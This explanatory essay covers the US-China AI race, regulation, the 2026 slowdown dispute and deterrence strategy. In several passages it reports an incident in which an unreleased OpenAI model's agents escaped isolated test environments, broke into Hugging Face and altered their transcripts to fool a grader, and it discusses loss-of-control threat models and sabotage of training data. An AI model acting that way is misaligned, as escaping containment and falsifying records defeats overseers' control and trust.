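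A post on Astral Codex Ten accused David Sacks of inconsistency because he opposed safety regulation for the sake of the race with China while supporting chip exports that would help China much more. Sacks can answer that he defines winning as having the world use American technology. Johnson avoids this conflict because he would limit chip sales and keep regulation light. The same post observed that the people who care most about the race spend most of their energy on export controls and "barely think about AI safety at all".

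### How close the race is

Some researchers measure the gap by asking how many months ago American models reached the scores that Chinese ones reach now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure. Others compare scores on the same day. Caixin Global (2026) reported such a comparison from Stanford University, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported one from Bloomberg Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The results look very different:

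| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| US government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, April 2026 | 2.7% |
| LiveBench, October 2026 | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 65 points against 47 |

The percentages are hard to interpret. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, but good models tend to score close together near the top of a test, so a small gap can represent several months of work. Results also depend on which tests are included. Artificial Analysis had recently added some on which Chinese models did worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Developers also choose tests that favour their own models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01,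 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

Even one index can give two answers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points, or four months on average. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which would make 8 points worth more than four months:

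8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The difference probably arises because the frontier advances in jumps. A single strong release can widen the gap by several points at once, even though the open models are still only a few months behind the previous leader.

All these measures use public models. American companies often keep their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead. The lead in compute is larger. The article cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers appear to recover about half of that lead through distillation.

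Some people accept these figures and still expect China to speed up because it has more electricity, engineers and data. Qian answers each point in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use it for AI without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories train their models largely on the same Western internet as American ones, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and China's big platforms don't share their data.

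The first premise is therefore partly true. Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". A lead of that size is short enough to lose, but a delay of a few days would matter little. The figures support Sacks, provided that a rule would cause a month's delay.

### What the rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, based his estimate that safety laws would add 1% or 2% to training costs on the laws that California and New York have passed and a similar federal proposal. These require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers. He started with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests on annual budgets that he put at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed a large company $25 million for the same work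 and compared this with the low end of his guess at what OpenAI's next major model would cost to train:

$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1%

People at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff time and delay, and suggested 1%, a figure ten times higher. The other 1% was for later laws, which might require outside audits and chip tracking.

A sceptic can reply that Alexander treated delay as a financial cost. A rich company can easily afford $25 million, but it cannot recover a month that its best engineers spent preparing for an audit or waiting for an official's answer. His 1% figure also comes from informal conversations. And laws tend to grow, so a company might reasonably oppose a cheap one because stricter rules may follow. Alexander concedes that future rules could be strict enough to slow American AI substantially, but he objects to the claim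 that this is already happening.

The size of the slowdown matters more than the exact size of the lead. As an illustration, suppose the American lead is four months, a rule slows American progress by 5%, and China keeps its present speed. Over two years the United States would lose:

24 months × 5% = 1.2 months

Other slowdowns give these results, with a seven-month lead for comparison:

| Slowdown | Months lost in two years | What remains of a 4-month lead | What remains of a 7-month lead |
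|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 3.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.8 months | 5.8 months |
| 25% | 6 | China leads by 2 months | 1 month |

A four-month American lead would disappear within two years only if regulation slowed American progress by at least about 17%. This calculation probably overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed.

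Some rules might help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, while hawks have mostly settled for voluntary guidance on the subject. Alexander also argues that a modest law now could prevent a much stricter one passed in a panic after an accident.

Alexander worries much more about laws on how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 act would have required annual discrimination assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. A trillion-dollar developer can absorb that cost, but a small business might decide not to use AI at all. China hopes to win by using AI in factories and public services, so Alexander thinks laws that discourage its use could do real damage. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the act with one that mainly requires companies to notify people.

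The industry's trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Its economist chose the assumptions about adoption, so the figure is weak evidence. The group also counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, which makes the complaint about a patchwork of state laws more plausible.

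### China's own rules

China regulates AI more strictly than the argument suggests. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In practice this works like a licence. Officials test whether the model gives forbidden answers, and a national standard calls for developers to filter their training data and check the model against a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with threats to the socialist system and national unity. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

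These Chinese rules mostly concern politics and have little to do with the dangers that safety advocates worry about. They do not cover models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad, and the government's guidance on loss of control and biological weapons is voluntary. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model without breaking the rules, and American developers could reasonably complain if they alone had to pay for tests of catastrophic risk.

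Still, for three years China's leading developers have needed official approval for their public chatbots, and they have stayed within months of the American frontier. This is evidence that a review before release would not cripple an AI industry, although Chinese companies can learn from American models.

### What second place would mean

As with chip controls, the importance of being first depends on how capable one expects AI to become. According to the Los Angeles Times, many people in the industry expect that the first company whose models can improve themselves will pull away from everyone else. If AI spreads slowly, as earlier technologies did, being six months behind matters much less.

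People who think second place would be a disaster also have the most reason to fear the technology itself, because a system powerful enough to give China lasting dominance could also do enormous harm if its American developer lost control of it. The fourth premise is therefore a reason both to move fast and to test models carefully, so it does not determine how strict a law should be.

### Disclosure and licensing

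The bills that opponents describe as a gift to China would do very different things:

| Measure | Main requirement | Could officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law) | Publish safety plans, report incidents | No |
| Utah's HB 286 (failed) | Publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and outside audits | Only for "imminent catastrophic risk" |
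| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Yes, after a serious incident |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Reasonable care, government audits | Yes, but developers could go to court |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Federal testing | Yes, before release |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. The draft bill described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) is much closer to licensing. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

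The argument is very weak when applied to a disclosure law. Frontier developers already write most of these documents, and the cost is close to the 1% line in the calculation above. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and American models were still clearly ahead that November, though tighter chip rules and better defences against copying may have helped. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that disclosure and outside audits were drawing support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

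The White House has nevertheless opposed such laws. In February 2026 it told Utah's Republican Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill, by a fellow Republican, would have required large developers to publish plans and report incidents within 15 days, requirements that could hardly have affected the race with China. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House objected.

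The argument is stronger against licensing. An agency with too few experts could take months to approve a model, and a company that cannot predict whether its model will be approved may invest less in the next one. How much this would help China depends on whether officials can delay a model's training or only its release. A developer waiting for permission to release a model can keep using it internally and start training its successor. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the American lead might not shrink. A law that limited training would slow American developers directly, and hawks have good reason to ask what China would do in the meantime.

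## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies said that frontier development should slow down. President Trump refused, mainly because of China. Not all China hawks supported him. Dario Amodei, who had started the argument, wanted tighter chip controls than Trump did.

### From the 2023 letter to the Hugging Face breach

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Hawks rejected the letter because it did not mention China. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, said a pause would simply benefit China. Senator Mike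 Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told an Armed Services hearing that the greater risk was to stop while competitors leapt ahead. Jason Matheny, then head of RAND, told the same hearing that an international pause would be nearly impossible to verify.

Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares safety work on the models of that year to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time.

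In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The model's agents communicated through a software repository that their isolated test environments shared, and together they broke into Hugging Face, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. They also changed the transcripts of their activity to try to fool the automated grader. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the breach gave politicians a real example of AI systems escaping their developer's control. Even a hawk with no interest in theories about misaligned AI could recognise it as a security failure.

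On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". At its launch 1,134 people had signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked for less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier" later. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made the letter easier to sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that none of the companies could risk slowing down alone.

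### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outrun developers' ability to understand and control them. He also worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

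1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

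Under this plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making each one safe. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before models became dangerously capable.

Amodei did not want China to use a slowdown to catch up, so he asked for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and better security at AI laboratories. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, lists four levels of possible agreement with Beijing in his essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarised his third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It is therefore hard to tell how seriously he takes the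 full pause in his own scheme.

Amodei's plan follows the lead-time argument and has the same problem, because it relies on China cooperating with a country that is trying to keep it behind. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubted that Beijing would negotiate after Amodei described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not stop alone but asked how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

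### Support and rejection

Within two days Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had backed Amodei. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing to 2027, citing safety. None of the three said how much they would slow down, a column in The New Indian Express pointed out. It added that in August Musk and the heads of Meta and Nvidia had phoned Trump to stop a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry. Jensen Huang of Nvidia openly disagreed with the slowdown. Trump called him while he was speaking at a conference on 14 September and told the audience that the danger was "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

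Trump also argued that he already had enough power over the companies and that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The first claim had some basis, since his administration had used export law in June to restrict Anthropic's newest models. But export law limits who may receive a model and does not slow its training. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that a moratorium would let China get ahead, although Amodei had not asked for one.

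David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them. The Los Angeles Times reported that he accused them of wanting to suspend competition law to "form a cartel" and suggested that they were really worried about lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits gives each company a reason to be careful, but courts act after the damage, and no company could pay for the largest disasters that Amodei described. Amodei wanted common rules because a company that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't.

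Sacks's suspicion is more persuasive when applied to the evaluators. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators for $1 billion over five years. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for the government and do not depend on the bank for their pay.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so named because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei said it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The promises do not limit how fast the companies work.

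### What the hawks said

Neither Trump nor Johnson spoke for the China hawks. Trump had cleared the H200 for sale to China over many hawks' objections, and Johnson led a chamber whose members disagreed about AI rules.

Some Republicans also opposed a slowdown. Ted Cruz said that if "killer robots" were inevitable, he would rather they were American. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American AI and expect China to do the same, according to MeriTalk. He did not rule out legislation, but said a bill on guardrails might have to wait until 2027.

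Other hawks focused on chips. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, held a news conference to demand votes on Tom Cotton's and Pete Ricketts's export bills. Schumer said Trump "could take action today" to keep advanced AI hardware and software from China, Roll Call reported. Export controls were the part of Amodei's plan that hawks already supported, and they could press for them without taking a position on the pace of American development.

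A few hawks moved closer to the safety camp. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, and Bill Foster, the Democratic sponsor of the chip-tracking bill, were on the list of speakers for a September conference called the Pro-Human Assembly. So was Steve Bannon, according to Common Dreams (2026). The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter hawks had dismissed, organised the conference. Appearing at the same event as Bernie Sanders does not commit Blackburn or Foster to a pause. Josh Hawley made a more specific proposal, a bill with Richard Blumenthal that would require federal testing before release. The hawks who shifted seem to have moved mostly towards testing, which delays a dangerous model but lets development continue.

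Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". By November he was the administration's main public advocate of talks with Beijing about AI safety. He still wanted to win the race, but he had accepted that the two countries could cooperate on some risks while competing.

### When each side would slow down

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or slow down. The table scores the outcomes for the United States from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). China would score its own outcomes the same way.

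| Outcome | If winning alone is best | If slowing together is best |
|---|---|---|
| United States races, China slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| United States slows, China races | 1 | 1 |

If winning alone is best, the United States should race whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China slows, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2, although both would get 3 by slowing together.

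Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which the United States and China would both do best to slow down together, but each has to race if the other does. Slowing together is better because racing makes war and loss of control over AI more likely for both countries. They could still end up racing simply because neither trusts the other. Each could reduce that risk by credibly promising to slow down if the other does.

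The two cases differ only in whether winning alone beats slowing together. That depends on three things: how much a country gains by winning alone (W), how much it loses if AI escapes control (C), and how likely racing is to cause that loss (p). If slowing together would remove the danger completely, racing against a rival that has slowed is worthwhile only when:

(1 − p) × W > p × C

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models a similar choice and uses a 15% chance of catastrophe, taken from a survey. With that figure, racing is worthwhile unless losing control would be at least 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good:

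0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7

If the chance of losing control is 1%, losing control would have to be 99 times as bad. Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the danger is a hoax, so for him W is enormous and p is close to zero. His conclusion follows from those beliefs, but game theory cannot show whether they are true.

Even when both countries would prefer to slow down together, they may also not trust each other to do it. If the scores in the table measure how good each outcome is, the United States should slow down only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do so too. If falling behind would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 87.5%. A hawk who shares all of a safety advocate's fears about AI, but thinks falling behind would be a disaster, may therefore demand much stronger proof that China is complying.

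The KU Leuven preprint also considers a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, the model suggests that the laggard stops sprinting if it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. Amodei could reply that a laggard without enough chips can't sprint very fast. But the finding is a good argument for telling Beijing about accidents like the Hugging Face breach, because telling Beijing harms the United States much less than slowing down does.

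### What verification would need

Cold War treaties worked best when each side could count what the treaty limited. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. Amodei suggests the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s as a model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Those talks limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions.

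| What an agreement limits | What inspectors would have to see |
|---|---|
| Total computing power | Chip factories' records, imports, and the data centres themselves |
| Size of a training run | Tamper-proof logs of the work each group of chips has done |
| Speed of self-improvement | Research plans, experiments and how much of the work AI systems do |

A limit on training runs would also need constant revision. If training methods keep improving about 2.8-fold a year, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to fall within a year to:

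10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2.8 ≈ 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Sanders cites as a precedent the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who also distrusted each other. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country let the other's inspectors visit its bases and watch the gates of a missile factory, which shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. But inspectors checking for recursive self-improvement would have to read the research that American laboratories most want to keep from China, whereas the missile inspectors did not need to learn how to build a better missile. Hawks who have spent years asking the laboratories to shut out Chinese spies would find that hard to accept, and Beijing would probably object to American inspectors for the same reason.

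A treaty could begin with total computing power, the easiest of the three to check, though China would have to open its own chip industry to inspectors.

### Whether an American pause would slow China

In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that people cannot control and pause the most advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Casar also wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China" but would not wait for one before pausing. He argues that Chinese models "get trained on American models", so a pause in the United States would slow China too.

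He is partly right, because Chinese developers make up for much of their compute shortage by distilling American models. Without new ones to distill, they would have to make more of their own discoveries.

But they would still have the existing American models to learn from, and China would go on doing its own research. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and work at half their usual speed during an American pause. They would catch up in:

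7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 months

Casar's argument therefore supports a pause of a few months much better than one that lasts until Congress creates an agency and the agency writes its rules, which could easily take years. He also says export controls could slow the spread of dangerous systems, and they would give a pause more time before China caught up.

Casar thinks American restraint would show Beijing that Washington was serious, while Guthrie expects Beijing to take advantage of it. The payoff table helps explain their disagreement. If China most wants both countries to slow, an American pause it believed in would give it a good reason to slow as well, but if it most wants to win alone, the pause would help it do so.

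### How China read the dispute

The evidence on what China wants is mixed. The Chinese government rejected a slowdown and called the American debate fearmongering. Yet in the same week its spy chief warned that AI could endanger Communist Party rule, and officials updated their AI safety framework. The warning and the update both concerned threats to the Chinese state, and neither required Chinese developers to slow down.

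*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who believed that both Amodei and Trump's officials wanted to contain China and keep the United States dominant. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no American company would really slow down, because they "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

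This fairly describes part of Amodei's plan, since he openly wants to keep the American lead, but it leaves out the legal restraints he wants for American companies, including his own. It fits Sanders and Casar even less well, because their bill would stop the most advanced American development before China had agreed to anything.

### Talks with China since September

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

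On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). That could be useful even if neither country trusted the other enough to slow down, because American and Chinese laboratories can both learn to recognise a dangerous model without revealing how they built their own. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

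Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. He saw no conflict between the agreement and competition, and said the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement was not in any written statement from the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) said Chinese state media reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more weapons but is less precise, because neither side has defined a major operation.

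Trump sounded more open to rules after the trip. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", although at the summit he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent promised to keep limits on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' remote access to them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The administration had thus adopted part of Amodei's third step by talking to Beijing about safety while restricting its access to chips, but it had not accepted his call for American companies to slow down. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

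## Whether hawks see uncontrolled AI as a threat or a weapon

China hawks who expect AGI disagree about what would make it dangerous. Some regard it as a weapon that the United States must build before China does. Others worry that a misaligned system would threaten both countries, whichever built it. A few strategists have tried to plan for both dangers together. It matters which view a government acts on, because the first is a reason to hurry and the second is a reason to test.

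### The case for building it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who accused the laboratories of handing their secrets to China, made the fullest case for AGI as a weapon in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of June 2024. He expected AGI as soon as 2027, according to Lawfare. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that billions of automated scientists and engineers would squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress a year, a two-year lead would be worth:

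2 × 10 = 20 years

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can do. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He argues that a country with superintelligence might even overcome nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

The calculation depends on its forecast, and armies would still need time to build new weapons and learn to use them, even if machines designed them in days. At the forecast rate, the American lead of about seven months on Epoch AI's index would amount to less than six years of progress, well short of the Gulf War gap. Aschenbrenner replies that AI research might accelerate so sharply that a few months would separate human-level systems from far better ones.

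Aschenbrenner (2024) calls reliably controlling advanced AI systems "an unsolved technical problem", and he thinks the United States might have to delay for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could trust them. This is a military version of the lead-time argument. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the plan still assumes AI will stay controllable, and that research on deceptive models has weakened this assumption.

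The first recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation left out Aschenbrenner's caveats and set no conditions on safety or control. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before almost anyone else's.

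All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it had 32 recommendations on subjects from biotechnology to online shopping, so their votes are weak evidence of how carefully each had considered this one. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare". Congress has not set up such a programme. President Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 used the same comparison with the Manhattan Project, but it is an Energy Department effort to use AI in scientific research.

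### Misaligned AI as an adversary

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Some of the discussion was about losing control of AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told members that there were two races with China. He wanted the United States to win the race over commercial and military uses of AI, but he thought a race to superintelligence could leave both countries with a system that neither controlled.

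Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats people face. She asked whether an AI that escaped any country's control, including America's, could become an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's top Democrat, said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

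The bill would be hard to enforce, because an agency would have no reliable way to check a model's values. Whether a model obeys the law is easier to test, though only in situations that testers think of. Still, Krishnamoorthi wanted tight controls on chips for China and was proposing the same safety standard for both countries. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI is dangerous only in the wrong hands.

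Hawks who think a misaligned system could spread should want Chinese developers to know how to prevent an accident, because Americans could be harmed too. If AGI were simply a weapon, an accident in a Chinese laboratory would be good news for the United States.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept both fears. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang was running Scale AI, a data company with military contracts, when the paper came out.

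Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that China would have a reason to stop an American project if it learned that the project was close to superintelligence. China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of the system, and at their mercy if they kept control. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Data centres are fairly easy to disrupt, so each government should expect the other to disable any bid for dominance before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

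They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power.
4. A physical attack destroys the data centre or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

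They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

The scheme would require each government to make its escalation ladder clear, so that the other did not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Both should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They would also need inspections to tell a dangerous project from a data centre used to answer customers' questions. An AI system might inspect each site and report only whether the site complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

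Hendrycks and colleagues take loss of control more seriously than most writing about the race does. They imagine an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person, running in 10,000 copies:

100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000

That would equal a million researchers. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. They write that if someone started this process at full speed with today's safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

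"Superintelligence Strategy" therefore rejects the Review Commission's Manhattan Project, because satellites would detect it, many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens, and Beijing would act before it was finished. This argument is probably the most useful part of the paper for hawks, because it does not require MAIM to work perfectly. A serious chance that China would attack the project is enough to make it a bad idea.

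Some military writers also combine the two views. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from the Marine Corps University Press, argues that the "Free World" should win the race to AGI and avert existential dangers that "remain for any winner".

### Red lines that are hard to see

Nuclear deterrence relied on things that governments could count, and American analysts still imagined a missile gap. AI is harder to monitor. Kritski and Almeida (2026) observe in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that its capabilities are difficult to measure and change very quickly. Much of the progress also comes from ideas, which satellites cannot photograph.

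A threat of sabotage deters a government only if it expects the other side to notice in time and succeed. Suppose, as an illustration, that China had a 60% chance of spotting the decisive American project and a 50% chance of disabling it once it had:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

A president who believed that superintelligence would bring permanent dominance might accept a 30% risk of failure. A government might also overestimate its rival, as the Air Force did in 1960, and attack a project that posed no threat.

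The other main objection is that there is no agreement on which projects would justify an attack. The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI that does AI research entirely on its own. AI systems already do much of that work under human direction, so whether American companies have crossed the line depends on how one defines it. Because the research is being automated gradually, there is no obvious moment to attack.

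No government is publicly known to have sabotaged an American data centre over this. Perhaps Beijing sees no threat yet, cannot tell whether there is one, or has acted in secret. Hendrycks and his co-authors like covert attacks because the victim may mistake them for ordinary software faults, which avoids a crisis. But an attack that the victim never recognises cannot deter anybody. To reduce uncertainty, they propose more transparency and inspection, which would face the same verification problems as an agreement to slow down.

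### Whether the builder would be in control

*Against racing to AGI* lists four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. Controlling AGI while rivals do not would give a country a decisive advantage.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Other countries are racing or soon will be.

The second assumption is about controlling AGI, though readers can easily mistake it for one about building AGI. Confusing the two would have been harmless with the first atomic bombs, because a bomb has no goals and stays where its owners put it.

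"Control" can also mean either protecting a model's weights so that other people can't use it, or making the model do what its owner intends. A laboratory that is secure against spies might still fail at the second. Many hawkish proposals, including most of those on chips and theft, deal only with the first.

The agent incidents of 2026 are evidence about whether American developers can control their AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the most advanced of these developers, which had tried to isolate them. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, had similar failures. Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea* reports that Anthropic later reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and said it had found no other incidents as serious.

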